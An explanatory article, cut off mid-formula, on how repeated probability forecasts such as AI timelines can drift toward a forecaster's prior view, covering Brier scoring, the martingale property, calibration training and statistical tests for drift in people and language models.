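# Drift in repeated probability judgements and whether calibration training corrects it

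## Forecasting the same event more than once

Forecasting panels, prediction websites and research groups often ask people for the probability of the same event several times before the outcome is known. This lets people update their estimates as new evidence arrives. It also records how their estimates change, and some of those changes may have causes other than new evidence.

Suppose a panel asks a forecaster every quarter for the probability that advanced AI will arrive by 2035. She joined with the general view that AI progress is fast and will stay fast. She answers 60% in January, 63% in April, 66% in July and 70% in October. The news over those nine months may have justified the whole rise. Or the news may have been mixed, and she may have given full weight to the encouraging half while finding reasons to discount the rest. We can't tell which happened from her four answers alone. The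 first question is therefore whether repeated forecasts move toward a forecaster's initial general view further than the evidence warrants. If they do, the second is whether calibration training or feedback from resolved questions stops this drift.

A *rating* is the probability that a person or a language model states for a claim on one occasion. If a forecaster rates the same claim in January and again in April, the January rating is her *previous rating* in April (some papers call it the "prior"). Her *prior stance* is the general view she held before the series of ratings began. Ideally, a researcher measures this stance separately, for instance with a questionnaire before the January round. Otherwise, the researcher has to use the first rating as a substitute. *Drift* is a movement of ratings, toward the prior stance, that the evidence received does not justify.

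Real forecasters work in much the same way. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). Of these, 264 answered the same question about AI's impact on society twice, nine months apart. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives AI timelines, which are forecasts of when a defined level of advanced AI will arrive. Its forecasters intend to revise them regularly as evidence comes in.

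### Scoring ratings against outcomes

Researchers usually judge a forecaster by comparing her ratings with what happened. *Calibration* is how closely her stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so if she is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims she rates at 70% prove true. *Discrimination* is how well her ratings separate true claims from false ones. She can have either without the other. For example, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Some papers call discrimination "resolution", but here a *resolved question* is one whose answer has become known.

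The *Brier score* combines both qualities in one number. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim proved true, 0 if it proved false), averaged over forecasts. Lower is better. Here are ten made-up forecasts:

| Claim | Rating | Outcome | Difference | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
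| 3 | 0.90 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 1 | −0.80 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The last column adds up to 2.45, so the Brier score is 0.245. This is barely better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, and slightly worse than the 0.24 from answering 40% every time, which requires knowing only that four in ten claims come true. The ratings still carry information, since claims rated at 90% proved true three times as often as claims rated at 20%.

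A standard decomposition, which Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out and extend, shows where the points went:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty is the score of someone who always answers with the overall frequency. Here that frequency is 40%, which gives a score of 0.24. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each rating and the frequency with which claims at that rating proved true. Claims rated 90% were true 60% of the time, a squared gap of 0.09, and claims rated 20% were true 20% of the time, so the average is 0.045. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those two frequencies and the overall 40%, which is 0.04. The total score is uncertainty plus miscalibration minus discrimination, or 0.24 + 0.045 − 0.04 = 0.245.

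If the forecaster had said 60% instead of 90% on the first five claims, her score would have improved to 0.200 without her knowing anything more about them. Calibration training aims at that kind of gain. To improve her discrimination, she would have to get better at telling true claims from false ones.

Published Brier scores use two scales. Merkle and Hartman add up the squared differences for every possible answer, "no" as well as "yes", which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question. On their scale, the ten forecasts score 0.49 and the worst possible score is 2.

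Their data come from a four-year geopolitical tournament, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, in which competitors updated their forecasts daily. One question of this type would be whether China and North Korea would have a substantial military conflict during 2014. The organisers averaged the daily scores within each question before averaging across questions, so that a question open for months would not outweigh one open for a week.

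Scores of this type measure how close a forecast is to the outcome, regardless of why the forecaster changed it. If advanced AI does arrive by 2035, raising her forecast from 60% to 70% reduces the squared difference from 0.16 to 0.09; if it doesn't, the change increases it from 0.36 to 0.49. Neither result shows whether she drifted. Tests for drift therefore examine how forecasts change over time, often using the *martingale property*, the rule that a coherent forecaster's expected next forecast equals her current one.

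### Asking for a probability or for a year

There are two common ways to ask for an AI timeline. A *fixed-years* question gives a date and asks for the probability that the event will have happened by then. A *fixed-probabilities* question gives a probability, such as 50%, and asks for the year by which the event is that likely to have happened. The panel in the opening example used fixed years. It could instead have asked the forecaster for the year by which the chance reaches 60%. In January, she would have answered 2035 if her forecasts were consistent.

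In principle, the answers to both questions are points on the same curve, which shows the cumulative probability of arrival over time. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, called the formats logically equivalent for that reason, but found that the machine learning researchers they surveyed did not treat them as equivalent. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, randomly gave each respondent one format or the other when asking about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 with fixed probabilities. A separate survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), found timelines 57% shorter with fixed probabilities. Nobody knows which format yields more accurate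 forecasts, so Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each respondent's three answers and give the two formats equal weight in the average.

If a panel changes its question format between rounds, its forecasts could shift by many years even though no one has changed their mind. A fixed-years question that asks about "ten years from now" also changes without being reworded, because the target date moves forward each round. Asking about "by 2035" instead keeps the event the same.

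When a forecast is a year, it also matters whether that year is the forecaster's *median* or her *mode*. The median is the year by which she puts the chance at 50%, and the mode is the single most likely year. The mode often comes earlier, because the possible dates stretch much further into the future than back toward the present. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that one of the people behind AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, had a mode of 2027 and a median of 2028 for its central event when the scenario came out. Several newspapers later compared the group's old mode with a new median and reported the difference as a change of view. The group published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct them.

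Conditions attached to a question also change the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel for the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist before 2100, and then for the year it will arrive if it arrives by then. That year excludes the chance that AGI arrives later or never, so it is earlier than an unconditional median would be. Another question asked respondents to predict what share of the panellists would say in 2030 that a rapid-progress scenario best matched events. A report first presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of the scenario itself, and a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the post announcing the panel, welcomed the correction. A series that mixed predicted shares of opinion with probabilities would show a jump even if no forecaster had changed their mind.

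### Training and feedback

*Calibration training* is instruction or practice meant to make stated probabilities match frequencies. A typical example is Calibrate Your Judgment, a free application from the foundation Open Philanthropy, which Muehlhauser (2018) introduced in *New web app for calibration training*. The foundation stopped maintaining it in 2024. Users answer trivia, simple mathematics and political questions, judge correlations by eye from a scatter plot, and state how likely each of their answers is to be right. The lead developer, Greenberg (2018), explains in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* that users see a score immediately after every answer, and a calibration curve that plots how often they were right against how sure they said they were. He wanted a confident right answer to gain the most, a confident wrong answer to lose the most, and an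 answer of 50% on a yes-or-no question to earn nothing.

Greenberg wanted the score to appear immediately because animals learn faster from quick rewards and may learn nothing from slow ones. He speculated that people also learn most efficiently without a delay. The analogy is loose, since he admits that people can learn prediction tasks with long delays. Immediate feedback doesn't guarantee improvement either. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) tested training built on his scoring rule in two experiments and found no improvement in calibration.

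Forecasters can also receive feedback on real forecasts as the questions resolve. With *outcome feedback*, a forecaster learns whether each claim proved true. With *performance feedback*, she sees her scores or her calibration over many ratings. Onkal and Muradoğlu (1995), in *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices*, tested both kinds in one experiment. For four weeks, 68 business students in Ankara forecast the weekly price changes of 34 companies on the Istanbul exchange, dividing 100% among six ranges from "decrease more than 10%" to "increase more than 10%". One group received the latest closing prices. Another also saw each actual change marked beside the probabilities they had given. The performance feedback group received all of that plus an overall accuracy score, a calibration score, and a comparison for each range between the average probability they had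 given it and how often prices had landed there. A student in that group might learn that she had given large rises an average probability of 20% when only 5% of the shares rose that far. She could have worked this out from the closing prices, but only by tallying the results herself.

Forecasters can receive feedback on several aspects of their performance. Benson and Önkal, in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, tested feedback on calibration, on discrimination, and on how closely forecasts and outcomes move together. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared performance feedback with "environmental" feedback, meaning information about the subject of the questions, and found that performance feedback reduced overconfidence. The distinction seems useful in the case of the ten scored forecasts,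 where the forecaster can learn from her own record that her 90% should be 60%, but not which of the five claims were false.

### Why AI timelines are a hard case

All of these methods require forecasts to be checked against answers. Answers to trivia questions are available in seconds and answers to stock market questions in a week, but the main question of an AI timeline may stay open for years. Anthony (2020) posted that question on the forecasting website Metaculus in January 2020 as *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, with a closing date of 1 January 2200.

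A forecaster who rates the same claim every quarter from the start of 2027 to the end of 2035 produces 36 ratings but only one outcome, which isn't enough to check whether things she rates at 70% happen 70% of the time. Any useful feedback has to come from other questions, and what she learns from them must carry over to this claim. According to Onkal and Muradoğlu, researchers were already disputing in the 1980s whether results from general-knowledge questions apply to forecasts at all. A practice question about next month is also much more like forecasting a stock price than forecasting the arrival of advanced AI.

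Definitions differ too, and the choice among them can move a date by decades. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* lists about a dozen candidate events, from several versions of AGI to the automation of some fraction of the cognitive tasks people did in 2020. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the latest survey by the research group AI Impacts, researchers put the 50% date for machines outdoing people at every task at 2042, and the 50% date for the automation of every occupation at 2098, although the two events sound nearly the same. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in the previous round and could not explain it, though they suspected it might matter that the occupations question first made people think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

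A loose definition lets a forecaster's prior views influence her rating. Someone who doubts that advanced AI is near can raise her standard for it slightly each time a new system appears, which keeps her rating low without her disputing any of the evidence. Precise wording limits this but may not remove it, because people still have to decide whether a system meets the definition. In Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts settles any dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's question depends on whether more than half of the panel agree that AGI exists, so the forecasters also help to decide the outcome.

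Finally, many raters have taken a public position. The AI 2027 team kept 2027 in the title after one member's median had moved to 2028, partly because 2027 was still his most likely year and partly because, according to the Astral Codex Ten post, "it would be annoying to change". This is a poor example of drift, because he had revised his forecast and the team said so. But public revisions can attract unwelcome press coverage. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, later alleged substantial errors in several articles, including one in The Guardian headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Respondents to a confidential survey, such as the one Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran in 2016, can move a date by ten years without attracting such coverage.

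## What counts as drift toward a prior stance

The forecaster in the opening example raised her rating from 60% to 70% over nine months, always in the direction of the view she started with. Whether she drifted depends on how an unbiased person's ratings would have moved given the same news. An unbiased person could also have moved away from 60%, and could have moved more often in one direction than the other.

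### Why the expected next rating equals the present one

Let X equal 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. A coherent forecaster's January rating is the value she expects X to have, given everything she knows in January. Her April rating is the value she expects given all of that plus whatever she has learned since. In January she can't know what she will learn. But she can list the possibilities, work out the rating each would lead to, and average those ratings, weighting each by its probability. Writing E for "expected value" and a bar for "given what she knows in":

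E[April rating | January] = E[ E[X | April] | January ] = E[X | January] = January rating

The middle step is the tower rule of probability theory. It holds because averaging over all possible news recombines the cases that the news would separate.

Suppose that in January a forecaster gives a 60% chance that advanced AI will arrive by 2035, and that a leading AI system will take a difficult test in March. She thinks the system has a 70% chance of passing if advanced AI is going to arrive by 2035, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The overall chance of a pass is therefore 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 50%. A pass would raise her estimate to 0.42/0.50, or 84%, and a failure would lower it to 0.18/0.50, or 36%. Because the two results are equally likely, her expected estimate after the test is the average of these, 60%. If it were 65%, she would already have a reason to say 65% in January.

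The rule applies to probabilities but not to every scale researchers convert them to. A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a post about forecasts on the Metaculus website, shows that the rule generally fails for log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. In the test example, the average of the two possible log-odds corresponds to a probability of about 63%, so anyone averaging on that scale would wrongly see an upward trend.

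Philosophers call the rule Reflection and agree that it has exceptions. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) restricts it to people who are certain that they will learn only true things and will update on them correctly. The rule also concerns only the forecaster's own expectation of how her forecast will change. Someone else who has already seen the test results can predict in February which way it will move, but this doesn't show a fault in her forecast.

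A forecaster can obey the rule without using her evidence well. Someone who answers 60% every quarter and never reads the news obeys it perfectly. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) make a similar point in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, noting that the judgements of someone who ignores a piece of evidence look just like those of a coherent person who never received it.

The rule is most informative when no new evidence arrives between ratings. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies it to a language model that answers the same question repeatedly, given only the question and its own earlier answers, so new evidence can't explain a systematic shift in those answers.

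### Entrenchment and return to stance

*Entrenchment* is unjustified movement further in the direction a rating already leaned, as when an optimist moves from 60% to 70% after mixed news. In a *return to stance*, evidence moves a rating away from the prior stance, but the rating later moves back toward that stance even though the evidence still holds.

Entrenchment and a return to stance can move the same rating in opposite directions. Suppose a sceptic joins the panel believing that advanced AI is far off and rates arrival by 2035 at 10%. In the spring, strong evidence rightly moves her to 60%, and nothing relevant happens over the summer. By October she may think of herself as someone who expects AI soon, interpret everything accordingly, and say 70%, which shows entrenchment. Or she may have forgotten much of the evidence but not her old view, and say 45%, which shows a return to stance.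 If a panel had equal numbers of both kinds of sceptic, their errors could largely cancel in the average.

The climb to 70% takes the sceptic further from the stance she joined with. It counts as drift toward a prior stance only if we treat her summer rating of 60% as the stance. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses "prior" in roughly this way. It studies language models, takes the belief at the beginning of a model's output as the prior and the belief at the end as the posterior, and defines belief entrenchment as a systematic tendency to update in favour of existing leanings. That measures drift toward the stance when the stance and the latest rating are on the same side of 50%, but the stance the sceptic joined with and her 60% rating are on opposite sides.

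Her slide back is also hard to classify. She moves against the direction her rating leans until she reaches 50%, then with it once she falls below 50%. A researcher who had only the previous ratings would therefore see the opposite of entrenchment followed by entrenchment, even if attachment to her old view caused the whole slide. Augenblick and Rabin mention that researchers can test for movement toward any value, but they have to know which value to test. This is the main reason to measure the stance separately, before the ratings begin.

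### Other patterns that resemble drift

The table uses invented figures to show the sceptic's judgements after the spring evidence. That evidence justifies a probability of 60% throughout, if we ignore the small effect of the deadline coming closer.

| Pattern | July | October | January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified rating | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Entrenchment | 60% | 70% | 78% |
| Return to stance | 60% | 45% | 30% |
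| Under-reaction | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| Noise | 64% | 57% | 61% |

*Under-reaction* means revising less than the evidence warrants. It leaves the sceptic too close to her old view, but that view doesn't change again until more evidence arrives. In Augenblick and Rabin's model, a person who under-reacts gives too little weight to new evidence, while a person with confirmation bias gives too much weight to what she already believes.

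Under-reacting to evidence and overweighting an existing belief can lead to similar ratings after one revision, but the ratings diverge over later quarters. A rating of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 60% is odds of 3 to 2, so the spring evidence must have been 13.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Someone who under-reacts might treat it as only 3.7 times as likely (the square root of 13.5), which takes her to 29%. Someone who overweights her existing belief might raise her odds to the power of 1.5 before adding the evidence, which turns 1 to 9 into 1 to 27 and takes her to 33%. If two quarters then pass without news, the first person stays at 29%, while the second applies the same excess weight to her latest rating each quarter and falls to 26% and then to 17%.

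The opposite error, *base-rate neglect*, is giving too little weight to what one already believes, and it pulls ratings toward 50%. If the sceptic slides from 60% to 52%, base-rate neglect and a return to her prior stance explain the change equally well, but base-rate neglect alone wouldn't take her down to 30%.

Psychologists use "confirmation bias" more broadly, for seeking, interpreting or recalling evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Confirmation bias in this sense is one possible cause of drift, and forgetting is another. He and colleagues argue that psychological measures of confirmation bias are unreliable and task-specific. They prefer to look for a statistical pattern over many ratings, because it is hard to tell in a single case whether a move toward one's existing view is justified or biased.

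*Noise* can look like a return to stance. If the sceptic's settled view is 60% but her answers scatter by a few points, a July answer of 65% will probably be followed by a lower one in October, even with no pull from her old view. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* found similar reversals in the daily community forecasts on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions, where a rise one day tended to precede a fall the next. The author attributed this to noise, partly because the pattern was weaker on questions with many predictions. A return to stance differs from noise in that it takes the sceptic below 60% rather than just back to it.

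*Anchoring* is the tendency of a person's estimate to move toward a number they have recently seen, whether or not it is relevant. If the October form displays the sceptic's July answer of 60%, anchoring will tend to keep her there, while her stance will tend to move her away. An organiser can test for anchoring by hiding the number or showing a different one, because neither change would affect her stance.

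A forecaster may also refuse to change her estimate because the evidence is weak. If she is at 60%, a news item that is 1.1 times as likely if the claim is true justifies a rise to 62%. Staying at 60% leaves her two points too low, while jumping to 70% leaves her eight points too high. The jump may be the more common mistake. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A careful forecaster can therefore look stubborn next to colleagues who over-react. But ten independent items of that strength, all in the same direction, justify a rise from 60% to about 80%, so a forecaster who dismisses each one as too weak to matter ends up about 20 points too low.

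### Why unbiased forecasts often move steadily one way

Gregory Lewis's *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023) argues that a run of changes in one direction is not suspicious in itself. The martingale property requires only that the possible next ratings average out to the current one, so a likely small rise can balance an unlikely large fall. Many people do find such runs suspicious. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, wondered about a Metaculus forecast that fell almost every day, since investors would soon bet against a stock that behaved like that. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has described slow movement in predictable directions as a mark of poor reasoning.

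*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives an extreme case, in which you are 99% sure who won an election and are about to open the newspaper. There is a 99% chance that your confidence will rise by one point and a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points.

Lewis imagines a forecaster who, in January 2022, gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as French president. If she is right to favour him, the next piece of news is more likely to be good for him than bad. Good news might move her to 63%, and bad news, which would surprise her more, to 54%. These figures average 60% if good news is twice as likely as bad. After good news she has even more reason to expect good news next time, so her record may show a series of small rises. The optimist's forecasts of 60%, 63%, 66% and 70% could have come about in this way.

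A forecaster's next update can be more likely to move away from the outcome she thinks more probable. Carlsmith gives an example, which he credits to Katja Grace, of a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill. A mile on, there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. The risk of death is 8% now. There is an 80% chance that no sign appears and the risk rises to 10%, so the estimate will probably move toward death even though survival remains far more likely.

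Carlsmith explains that a coherent forecaster should never give more than a 1/x chance that her rating will grow x-fold. At 60%, the optimist could give up to an 86% chance of ever reaching 70%. The sceptic at 10% should have given at most a one-in-six chance of ever reaching 60%. Her jump is therefore much more surprising than the optimist's climb, and either the evidence was unusually strong or 10% was too low. Carlsmith made a smaller jump himself when he put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% in 2021 and more than doubled it soon afterwards. He advises people in that position to admit the mistake rather than hold the new rating down for the sake of consistency, which would itself be drift.

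Lewis's argument removes one reason to suspect the optimist, but there may be others. He recommends checking calibration over many questions, and guesses that weaker forecasters more often err by being overconfident and overreacting to recent news than by updating too slowly.

### A constant yearly hazard

The effect is strongest on questions with a deadline. Suppose that in January 2027 a forecaster gives a 50% chance that advanced AI will arrive by the end of 2036. She thinks the chance of arrival, called the hazard (h), is the same in every year that begins without advanced AI. The probability that it doesn't arrive in those ten years is then (1 − h)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives h = 6.7%.

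If 2027 passes without the event, nine years remain before the deadline. The probability of arrival in nine years is 1 − 0.933⁹, which is 46.4%. She could have predicted this fall with 93.3% confidence, and yet her expected rating was still 50%:

0.067 × 100% + 0.933 × 46.4% = 50%

The small chance of an arrival, which would have raised her rating to 100%, balances the likely fall of 3.6 points. Each further year without an arrival lowers the rating again, until it reaches zero at the deadline.

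On such a question, an unchanged rating can be a sign of drift. If the forecaster still says 50% in January 2028, she has in effect raised the yearly hazard from 6.7% to 7.4%. News of fast progress during 2027 might justify that. If there was no such news and she is an optimist by temperament, she has drifted toward her stance without changing her answer. Her rating should be compared with the one the evidence now justifies, here 46.4%, rather than with last year's.

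Real forecasters rarely believe the hazard is exactly constant. They also learn about it over time, so an uneventful year may lower the rating by more than 3.6 points, and an impressive new system may raise it.

### Why a median date can slip every year

Many AI timelines take the form of a median date, and the martingale property doesn't apply to medians. Under the same constant hazard, the median is always ten years away:

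| Uneventful years so far | Probability of arrival by end of 2036 | Median arrival date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | end of 2036 |
| 1 | 46.4% | end of 2037 |
| 2 | 42.6% | end of 2038 |
| 5 | 29.3% | end of 2041 |
| 9 | 6.7% | end of 2045 |
| 10 | 0% | end of 2046 |

Unlike with the probability, the chance that AI arrives doesn't fully cancel this slippage. In January 2027, there is a 93.3% chance that the median date will move later by one year, and a 6.7% chance that AI will arrive during 2027, which would make the date about nine years earlier. On average, the date moves later by about four months. A coherent forecaster can foresee this shift but has no reason to correct for it now, because a later date would no longer be her median.

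The *mean* arrival date does have the property if she is certain AI will arrive eventually. If each arrival is counted at the end of its year, the mean starts 14.9 years away. An uneventful year pushes it back by one year, and an arrival in the first year brings it forward by 13.9 years. Weighted by their probabilities, these shifts cancel out. But few people state a mean, and anyone who thinks AI may never arrive has no finite mean.

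Large swings in dates are also harder to judge than large swings in probabilities. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, which limits how much movement is plausible. Dates have no such limits, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any sequence of expected values, however erratic, some combination of possible outcomes and incoming news would make a coherent person likely to produce it. To judge a swing in dates, a researcher therefore needs to know how uncertain the forecaster was.

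If a panel's median forecast date moves back a year every year, its expected wait stays the same, so there may be no drift. If the date stays fixed for five years, the panel has steadily shortened its expected wait and should be able to identify the news that persuaded it to do so.

### Hard cases

A move toward a prior stance is drift if the evidence did not justify it, even if the stance turns out to be right. If the optimist climbs to 70% by discounting bad news and advanced AI arrives in 2033, she still drifted, and was lucky that her error was in the right direction. But if the sceptic over-reacted in the spring, when the evidence justified 30% and not 60%, her later slide to 30% corrects a mistake. This correction looks exactly like drift, and nobody can tell them apart without an independent judgement of how strong the evidence was.

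Next, suppose the test result that moved the sceptic to 60% turns out to be fabricated. If it was her only reason for moving, she should go back to 10%, and staying at 60% would be the error. *Superconditioning* (2024) lists misinformation, forgetting and manipulation among the reasons beliefs may shift without a response to new evidence. It also gives them as reasons why philosophers often restrict Reflection to cases where people gain information. A careful forecaster can allow for some of this in advance. If she updates on the fact that a laboratory *reported* the result, her 60% already includes some chance that the report is false, and learning of the fraud gives her further evidence.

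Cases where someone has forgotten evidence are harder to classify. *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains* retells a story by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius about a traveller to Shangri La, where the law forbids anyone who has entered to know which of two paths they took. A fair coin decides her path and sends her by the mountains. On the way she is certain of her route, but once inside she no longer knows it, and her probability that she came by the mountains should be 50%. She has returned to her starting probability without learning anything against the mountains, and given what she still knows, she has made no mistake.

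A panellist who can't remember in October what impressed her in April, and so slides back toward her earlier view, has drifted as defined here. The definition refers to the evidence she received rather than the evidence she remembers, because people who rely on the panel lose the benefit of that evidence whether or not she is to blame. The obvious remedy is for her to keep notes. But if a language model sees the evidence in one conversation and answers in a new one without it, the two ratings can't show drift, because the second doesn't rest on the same evidence.

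Lewis accepts the martingale property, but Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, argues that some rational people can violate it when their evidence is ambiguous. In his example, you see a few letters with gaps and must say whether any word fits. If you find a word, you know the answer. If you don't, there may be no word or you may have missed it, and Dorst thinks you may reasonably stay near 50%. On average, then, your confidence that a word fits rises, and you could have predicted this before looking.

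A standard Bayesian would reply that failing to find a word is evidence too. Someone who starts out 50% confident that a puzzle has a word, and who finds the word in 60% of the puzzles that have one, should drop to 29% after failing. Dorst answers that people can rationally be unsure how they should respond to a failed search. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* objects that a person who expects that in a moment they will value a bet at less than 49 cents should be willing to sell it for 49 cents now. Dorst maintains that people who update in the way he defends can't be led into a series of bets that guarantees them a loss.

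The dispute matters for AI timelines because much of the evidence is ambiguous, and an optimist may find flaws in discouraging results more easily than in encouraging ones. If Dorst is right, the optimist's ratings could rise predictably through a series of justified steps, which would break the martingale property without being drift. Dorst accepts that such steps can lead people to opinions they would at first have thought wrong. Readers of the optimist's forecasts would want to know about the rise whether or not it counts as drift.

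Finally, the definition of the event may change. If the panel's organisers replace "a system that can do most office work" with "a system that can do every job", and the optimist's rating falls from 70% to 40%, she has rated two different claims and the series has to start again. But if the wording stays the same and the sceptic's rating slides back because she has privately raised her standard, that is drift. A researcher who sees only her ratings cannot tell what caused it. Asking her each quarter which existing systems come closest to meeting the definition, and what they still lack, would help to reveal the change in her standard.

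## How drift is measured, and what the measures find in language models

A researcher has to judge the evidence to tell whether one forecaster's move from 60% to 70% is drift or good judgement. With many ratings, researchers can test for drift without judging the evidence. Nothing a coherent forecaster already knew should predict the direction of her next revision, so researchers look for anything that does, such as her previous rating, her previous revision or her prior stance.

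### Predicting revisions from the previous rating

He and colleagues subtract each previous rating from the one that follows to get the revision, and fit a straight line to a large number of them:

revision = a + M × previous rating + error

The constant a absorbs any shift that affects all ratings equally. The slope M, called the Martingale Score, should be zero for a coherent rater. If M is positive, high ratings tend to rise relative to low ones, as they do under entrenchment. If it is negative, the gap between them tends to narrow. For example, if M is 0.05 and the line crosses zero at 50%, a rating of 80% will rise by 1.5 points on average and a rating of 20% will fall by 1.5 points.

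Under-reaction also produces a positive slope. Suppose a forecaster moves from 50% to 60% on evidence that justified 70%. The claim is more likely than she thinks, so later evidence will tend to support it more than she expects, and on average her rating will rise again. A positive slope therefore doesn't distinguish a forecaster who under-reacts from one who inflates a belief she already holds.

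### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin start from the idea that a person who keeps changing her mind should be learning something. They measure movement as the squared change in a rating. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p) for a rating p, which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If a rating goes from p to q, then

movement − fall in uncertainty = (q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

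Multiplying out the brackets cancels the q² terms and leaves the product on the right. When the forecaster states p, only q is still unknown, and a coherent forecaster expects q to equal p on average. The product is therefore zero on average, so expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Adding up revisions extends the result to a series of any length.

The forecaster who gave a probability of 60% while awaiting a test result provides a check. She expected to move to 84% or 36% with equal probability. Either change is 0.24, so the movement is 0.24², or 0.0576. Her uncertainty starts at 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, and ends at 0.1344 or 0.2304. The two final values average 0.1824, so the expected fall in uncertainty is also 0.0576.

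If a series continues until the outcome is known, uncertainty falls to zero, so total expected movement equals the uncertainty at the start, however the news arrives. For someone who begins at 60%, that is 0.24. A forecaster who swings between 40% and 70% for years without growing more certain moves too much, while one who becomes nearly sure through tiny steps may be moving too little.

Because of the factor (2p − 1), movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty when ratings tend to go back toward 50%, and is less than it when they tend to go away from 50%. The test is therefore closely related to the regression, which measures whether ratings go toward or away from the sample average. Augenblick and Rabin show that over-reaction and base-rate neglect generally produce too much movement, while under-reaction and confirmation bias generally produce too little. The test cannot detect drift in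 either direction from a rating of exactly 50%, because the factor is zero there.

The optimist's ratings of 60%, 63%, 66% and 70% add up to a movement of 0.0034, while her uncertainty fell by 0.03, almost nine times as much. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no single series can establish that a forecaster moves too little, even with a gap this large, because some coherent forecasters are likely to move very little. For example, an observer who thinks a politician will win unless he commits a gaffe becomes slightly more confident on each quiet day. For a test of the average over many series, they suggest a total movement of at least 3 as a rule of thumb, which would take almost 900 records like the optimist's.

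### Correlated revisions

An older test compares each revision with the one before it. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, pointed out that if a forecast reflects all available information, its revisions should be uncorrelated with past revisions. He examined forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found positive correlations in 50 of 51 tests, so an upward revision tended to follow another upward revision. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* applied the same idea to about 1,200 revisions to the forecasts of four major forecasters and their consensus between 1978 and 1982. These were forecasts of quantities, but a coherent person's expected values and probabilities obey the same rule.

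Both entrenchment and slow absorption of news can produce positive correlation. A return to stance tends to produce negative correlation, because the rating moves with the evidence and then back toward the stance. Augenblick and Rabin expect this test to be worse than theirs at detecting the biases they study, but better at detecting a forecaster who over-reacts in one period and corrects herself in the next.

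A long series of forecasts is hard to find for any one event, so Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, examined pooling forecasts across events. Pooling gives Nordhaus's test more power when each event has only a few forecasts.

Pooling matters for another reason when a panel rates a single event. Suppose evidence arrives that is twice as likely if advanced AI will come by 2035 as if it won't. A coherent panellist at 50% should move to 67%, and one at 90% should move to 95%. The higher rating rises less, so a line through these two revisions has a slope of about −0.3. Equally strong evidence against would move them to 33% and 82%, for a slope of about +0.2. Neither panellist has drifted in either case. Such slopes average out over many events with different news, but not over a thousand panellists who all rate the same claim.

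### How noise misleads the tests

All these tests assume that people's stated ratings match what they think. But ratings also contain noise, so across a panel, high ratings will tend to precede falls even if nobody's view has changed.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, worked out the size of the error. If each rating contains an independent random error,

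measured slope = (true slope × belief variance − noise variance) / (belief variance + noise variance)

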